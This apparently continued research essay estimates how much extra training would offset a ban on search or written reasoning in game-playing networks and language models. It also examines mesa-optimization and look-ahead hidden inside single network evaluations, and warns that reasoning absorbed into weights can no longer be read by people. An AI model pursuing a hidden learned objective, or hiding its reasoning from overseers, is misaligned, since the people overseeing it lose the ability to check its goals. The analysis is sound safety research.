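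Training selects networks by how they behave, so the objective inside the network can be anything that led to good behaviour during training. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for red things instead of doors, in which case it would navigate skilfully to the wrong object in a maze with blue doors.

One response is to limit the network's opportunity to search. Hubinger and colleagues expect penalizing running time to make mesa-optimizers less likely, because training would then have to find good rules of thumb in advance and store them in the weights. The strictest version of this rule for a board-game program would remove the search tree and allow one network evaluation per move. That version is an extrapolation from their argument, and another of their suggestions, discussed below, supports the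 opposite approach.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked whether a fully trained AlphaZero is any good with its tree search turned off, which is the practical question behind such a rule. He had in mind the debate over how powerful an AI can be with and without mesa-optimization. One reply cited the rating of AlphaGo Zero's raw network and suggested using Jones's Hex results to calculate how much extra training would make up for the missing search.

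Anyone who concludes from such a calculation that a ban on deliberation is affordable relies on three premises:

- Extra training can make up for lost search.
- The rate measured on short searches holds for searches as long as those of strong programs.
- A program without a search tree does not deliberate.

### Catching up with a fixed target

Extra training can replace some search, as it did in Hex. In Go, 31 times the training made up for removing a search of 35 to 150 visits, and in chess, Leela-CF without tree search plays about as well as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations. In each case the searchless program caught up with a fixed target, and a competitor that trains as much and still searches would move ahead again.

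If Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of both budgets, a program that gives up a search of n nodes falls b × log10(n) points behind an otherwise identical rival, however long both of them train. A ban on search therefore works like a permanent handicap, equivalent to dividing training compute by a fixed factor. Forethought's essay cites an estimate that the compute used to train language models grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024. At that pace, losing a 64-node search in Hex amounts to a delay of 2.2 years, the time needed for the 34-fold increase in training compute that replaces it.

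Hubinger and colleagues have a toy model of why some tasks favour search at run time. Suppose a task has N different situations, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has P units of optimization to spend. Producing a network that can do x units of optimization for itself takes f(x) of them, and training spreads the rest evenly over the situations. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

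One more unit of x adds 1 to every situation and takes away f′(x)/N, so more built-in search is worthwhile as long as f′(x) is smaller than N. More varied tasks therefore favour search more strongly. Training has to supply about N × x more units to make up for losing x units in every situation.

Hex is far less demanding than this. The training that replaces a 64-node search takes about 10^8 times as much compute as the search itself, which is far smaller than the number of possible positions. Training can replace the search because positions have so much in common. If every position needed its own policy, no feasible amount of training would be enough. The comparison is loose, since the model measures optimization in bits and not in FLOP, but it suggests that a ban on deliberation would hurt most in tasks whose situations have little in common.

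### What a network loses when it absorbs a procedure

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of replacement outside games. They say a network *internalizes* a procedure when its weights change so that it gives the same answers in far fewer steps, and they name AlphaGo Zero as an example.

The main experiments trained transformers to track the state of a simple machine, such as a counter that resets to zero after reaching a set number. The transformer first learned to write down every intermediate state, for up to 25 steps. Training then removed those written states one at a time until the network had to give the final state directly. This often worked, and worked better in wide networks than in deep ones with the same number of parameters. But as the written states were removed, accuracy fell on inputs from outside the training distribution,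 apparently because the networks had found shortcuts that fail there.

Most of this loss would not show up in an Elo rating based on ordinary games. It may also explain why a searchless Go network lost to a script that placed stones almost at random and why a searchless chess network's rating fell by 515 points when the starting position changed, though neither case proves it.

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove a result about parity, the task of telling whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. A simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity by first writing out the steps and later internalizing them, while learning it directly from the answers is computationally hard. All the rates from games come from networks that learned from searches, their own or another program's, so a rule that also forbade search during training could require far more training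 compute to offset than any of these rates suggest.

### The price of a searchless AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero's raw network was rated 2,130 points below the full program. There are three ways to calculate how much more training the raw network would need to make up the difference, and they give very different answers.

| Method | Factors of ten | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hex exchange rate, applied to 1,600 simulations | 3.204 / 1.176 = 2.72 | 530 times |
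| Hex training slope, applied to 2,130 points | 2,130 / 500 = 4.26 | 18,000 times |
| Connect Four training slope, applied to 2,130 points | 2,130 / 220 = 9.68 | 5 billion times |

The calculation from the Hex exchange rate uses no Elo ratings from Go. It assumes that the gains from training and from search have the same ratio in Go as in Hex. The two slope calculations take the value of search from Go, and assume that ten times as much training adds as many Elo points in Go as it did in the smaller game.

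Much of the difference between 530 and 18,000 comes from the length of the search. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training, but the rated version had five seconds per move, enough for perhaps 10,000 to 20,000. At the Hex exchange rate, replacing a search of that length would take 2,500 to 4,500 times the training. The rest of the difference comes from how much search improves play. Ten times the simulations added about 500 points to AlphaGo Zero, compared with at most about 425 for the Hex agents. Jones also rounds his slope from 510 to 500, and using 510 would reduce the 18,000 to 15,000.

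The estimates of 5 billion and 18,000 differ only in the slope used. The slope divides the exponent, so halving it squares the required increase in training. The 5 billion estimate also combines a weak effect of training, measured in a small game, with the strong effect of search in a large one. This gives an exchange rate of about 0.44 factors of ten of search for each factor of ten of training. The KataGo results suggest a higher rate, between 1.0 and 1.5 when search is measured in visits. At those rates, replacing 10,000 to 20,000 simulations takes between about 460 and 20,000 times the training. That range includes both Hex-based estimates but is far below the one from Connect Four.

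A training increase of hundreds to tens of thousands of times is therefore a more believable estimate than one of billions, but it is still an extrapolation. The KataGo comparison covers a 31-fold increase in training, and Jones tested searches of no more than 512 nodes. Even a 530-fold increase is well beyond the 40-fold span that Villalobos and Atkinson give for tree search. If the gains from training flatten before the raw network reaches the target, no increase in training will be enough.

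AlphaGo Zero's self-play took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, if a game lasts 200 moves and one evaluation takes 33 billion FLOP, as in KataGo's 2022 network. The searchless version would need 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP if the multiplier is 530, about 5 × 10^27 if it is 18,000, and 1.5 × 10^33 if it is 5 billion. For comparison, a US executive order cited in Forethought's essay set its threshold for regulating AI models at 10^26 FLOP.

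The extra training needed also depends heavily on the target. To match AlphaGo Fan, which beat a professional in 2015, the raw network has to gain only 89 points, which takes 1.5 times the training at the Hex slope. Matching AlphaGo Master takes about 4,000 times the training. A ban on search would therefore require little extra training from a developer who needs a professional-level player, but far more from one who has to compete with the best searching programs.

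### The price in chess

DeepMind's largest searchless chess network is 412 points behind Stockfish. DeepMind increased training compute by enlarging the network, which added 198 points per tenfold increase in parameters at first and 134 later. At the first rate, closing the gap would take a network 120 times larger (10^(412/198)), and at the second, one about 1,200 times larger. Networks of every size were trained on the same number of examples, so training compute would grow by the same factors, from about 5 × 10^21 FLOP to between 6 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^24.

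Both figures assume that the slope stops falling. If it fell by a third with every further tenfold increase, the gains would be 134, 89, 60 and so on. Their total would approach 402 points, so the network would never catch up. Three networks are too few to tell which assumption is right.

The chess gap is a fifth of AlphaGo Zero's, but closing it by this route takes a lot of training compute. It would take only 7 times the training at the Hex slope, and 75 times at the Connect Four slope. One reason is that DeepMind spent the extra compute only on size, without improving the data or the design. Leela-CF has a design made for chess. When it evaluates every legal move, it is 167 points stronger than DeepMind's network and uses about a third of the compute per move. But producing its training data took a great deal of earlier search, so not all of the gain came from the design.

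A network 120 to 1,200 times larger also takes 120 to 1,200 times as much compute for each evaluation. Removing the tree saved test-time compute in Hex, but here it would greatly increase it. Stockfish is also a different program with its own evaluation, so the 412-point figure is for matching one particular engine, while the AlphaGo Zero figure compares the same network with and without a tree.

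### Larger boards and complexity theory

In Hex, the training needed for a given distance from perfect play grows about sevenfold with each added row and column. If the exchange rate is the same on every board, replacing a 64-node search always takes 34 times the training, but that multiple represents far more compute on a larger board. A searchless agent rated −500 needs about 6 × 10^16 FLOP of training on a 9×9 board. It would need 1.4 × 10^20 on 13×13 and about 1.6 × 10^25 on 19×19, the size of a Go board. The multiple could also grow, since larger boards may need longer searches, and replacing a 640-node search takes about 240 times the training.

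Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, seems to offer stronger evidence. Theorists generalize each game to an n × n board and ask how hard it is to decide who wins from a given position. This problem is PSPACE-complete for Hex, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows no faster than a power of n. It is EXPTIME-complete for chess without a limit on game length and for Go under the Japanese rules for repeated captures. No algorithm can solve an EXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of n. The same is true of Hex if P and PSPACE are different, which is widely believed but unproved.

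It follows that no single program with a polynomial time limit per move can play generalized chess or Go perfectly from every position. This holds equally for a program that runs a modest network once and for one that searches 1,600 nodes, or a million. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that a short search succeeds where a single evaluation fails.

These complexity results don't settle how much training can store in advance, either. They concern a single algorithm for all board sizes, but a developer can train a separate network for each size, using an exponential amount of compute. Most theorists doubt that polynomial-size networks could store everything required, but nobody has proved it. The results also concern perfect play in the worst positions as boards grow without limit, so they have no bearing on how well a network can play on an 8×8 chessboard. Jones's agents matched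 a perfect player on 9×9 Hex, although the general problem is PSPACE-complete.

### Look-ahead inside a single evaluation

Hubinger and colleagues doubted in 2019 that a network could play chess well without any search. They argued that if a simple network trained by reinforcement learning did play well, it would plausibly have learned to do something like a tree search internally, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. Searchless networks now play chess very well, so their internal computation is worth examining.

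Jenner and colleagues examined the policy of the Leela transformer T82. They started from 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that T82 solves and a weaker Leela network does not, since these are the most likely to require calculation. For each puzzle, they made one small change to the position that affects T82's choice of move but hardly affects the weaker network. They then ran T82 on the original position and, at one layer, overwrote its internal numbers for a single square with those from the altered position. If T82's confidence in the right move dropped, the square must have held information the network needed.

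The square where the player's second move would land, which is the third move of the winning line counting both sides, was unusually important. Overwriting that square in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, overwriting the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

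Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. When they set this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a small classifier to read the third move's destination from the network's internal numbers. The classifier was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same test on a network with random weights.

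The puzzles were specially selected. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player sacrifices a piece. The results were weaker for the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each position, so they showed look-ahead but not search, which requires comparing several lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) took both points further with the same network. Cruz found traces of the fifth move and, much more weakly, of the seventh, which seems to be near the limit. The attention head that carries information back from the third move also appears to do so from the fifth. In 609 positions where the network did not clearly favor either of two good lines, overwriting the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other, as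 expected if it were comparing them. Cruz grants that sophisticated pattern matching could produce the same results.

The later Leela network BT4 also processes candidate moves largely in parallel, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, which breaks the network's computation into small interpretable features and follows how they influence one another. This doesn't always produce the right move. In one position White can checkmate immediately, but BT4 assigns the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture. The paper attributes the mating move's low probability to features that exaggerate the need to defend.

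### When the network calculates a line and rejects it

Sandmann and colleagues checked whether look-ahead had broken down in the puzzles where T82 finds a winning move in a middle layer but later drops it. They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 such puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead. A classifier could still read off the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solved.

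Sandmann and colleagues then examined which moves each layer of the network favours. Early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent, while late layers increasingly favour moves that keep the player's own king safe. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led it to solve 519 that it had missed and miss 129 that it had solved. The preference for safety therefore seems to override a line that the network has already found.

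Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training targets, and it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training objective doesn't explain the override. A preference that works in most games apparently carried over to positions where it is wrong.

These findings are strong evidence that a program can deliberate without a search tree, since T82 calculates several moves ahead in at least some positions. It is much less clear whether T82 is a mesa-optimizer. The definition requires a search guided by an objective represented inside the network. These studies found look-ahead and some comparison of lines, but also found that other preferences can overrule the result. Because of this, developers can't tell what a network has calculated from its moves alone.

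### Whether shallow deliberation is safe enough

A defender of the ban can reply that a single evaluation allows far less deliberation than an open-ended search. Most of the chess evidence supports this. The traces of future moves fade by the seventh move, and BT4 solves fewer puzzles when the checkmate takes more moves. Sandmann and colleagues also found that the full Leela engine recovers the rejected solutions if it searches long enough. The engine can keep extending its search tree for as long as it has time, but its network has a fixed number of layers.

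The limit on a single evaluation may not be tight, though. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) studied transformers that look for a path through a network of points and one-way links. They proved that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) links ahead. That is 3 links with four layers, 5 with five and 9 with six, because each additional layer doubles the distance over which information has spread. The formula gives 4,097 links for 15 layers, the number in T82.

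Chess networks fall far short of this. In the theorem, the input lists every link and the transformer's width grows with the number of points. A chess network would have to generate the future positions itself, and there are far too many to represent. The theorem shows what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but training may not find them. Still, it shows that a rule of one evaluation per move limits look-ahead less as networks get deeper.

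The ban could encourage hidden search, because the developer has to make up for the lost tree. Hubinger and colleagues expect larger networks to be more likely to become mesa-optimizers, since they can represent more kinds of algorithm. Replacing the tree with a network 120 times larger would therefore make a hidden search more likely to emerge in training. They also suggest that a hard-coded search, such as MCTS, could reduce the benefit of learning one, because the program can already search. Removing the tree would restore that benefit. People can at least inspect a tree, since it records visits and values for actual positions.

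A limit on running time has another drawback in their analysis. If a mesa-optimizer arises anyway, the limit favours one with a simple substitute goal, because working out how each action serves the real goal takes longer. They therefore call the time penalty a double-edged sword. They also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. If it isn't necessary, even a complete ban on search could leave the original danger in place.

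This is all theoretical, and nobody appears to have compared the goals of two equally strong programs, one with a search tree and one without. The argument that removing the tree makes hidden search more likely is at least as plausible as the opposite argument.

### From board games to language models

The ban would matter most for language models, many of which now reason at length before they answer. Rates from games are close to estimates for these models. In the Forethought essay, Ord estimates that ten times the inference compute is worth 0.5 to 1 factors of ten of training compute, and he uses 0.7 as a rule of thumb. Suppose a model normally uses 100 times as much compute to reason as it would to answer directly. By Ord's rule, making up for a ban on reasoning would take 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 factors of ten more training compute, or about 25 times as much. His full range gives 10 to 100 times,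 and the Hex rate gives 50.

MIRI published a GPQA Diamond comparison that Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote during a fellowship there, and it depends less on games. At its stated rate, each tenfold increase in training replaces 1.4 tenfold increases in tokens, so replacing a 100-fold increase in tokens takes about 27 times the training. At the rate of 1.16 that the token counts imply, it takes 53 times. Ruiloba Portilla also estimates more directly that, on GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems, a model that doesn't reason before answering would need about 10 times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale.

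The agreement is encouraging but rough. Ord's figures derive partly from Jones, so they don't confirm the Hex rate independently, and Ruiloba Portilla counts tokens, which take more compute in a larger model. The rate also varies between tasks, whereas in Hex one rate described the whole board. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, the larger trained with nine times the compute. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token, but on another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller one gained more.

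Longer reasoning stops helping beyond some number of tokens, just as longer searches stopped helping the Hex agents. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla both describe such plateaus, and in Ruiloba Portilla's data the useful number of tokens has generally grown over time. As it grows, making up for a ban on deliberation would take more training compute. By Ord's rule, replacing a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute would take about 630 times as much training compute, if all of that increase is useful.

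Written reasoning also differs from tree search in what it explores. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the moves that language models consider when reasoning about a board game. The models looked fewer moves ahead than human players, who typically look 4 to 6 ahead in the same game, counting both sides' moves. The models that won most often tended to consider many first moves relative to how far they looked ahead. A rate based on trees that follow promising lines deeply may not describe what such reasoning adds.

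A language model forbidden to write out its steps could still calculate within each pass, as the chess networks do. Training could also move some of the written reasoning into the weights, where people can no longer read it. Tsilivis and colleagues note that earlier researchers managed this for multiplication but had mixed results on harder problems, where the absorbed reasoning could overfit to particular patterns. For such problems, extra training may not be able to replace written reasoning, however much is done.
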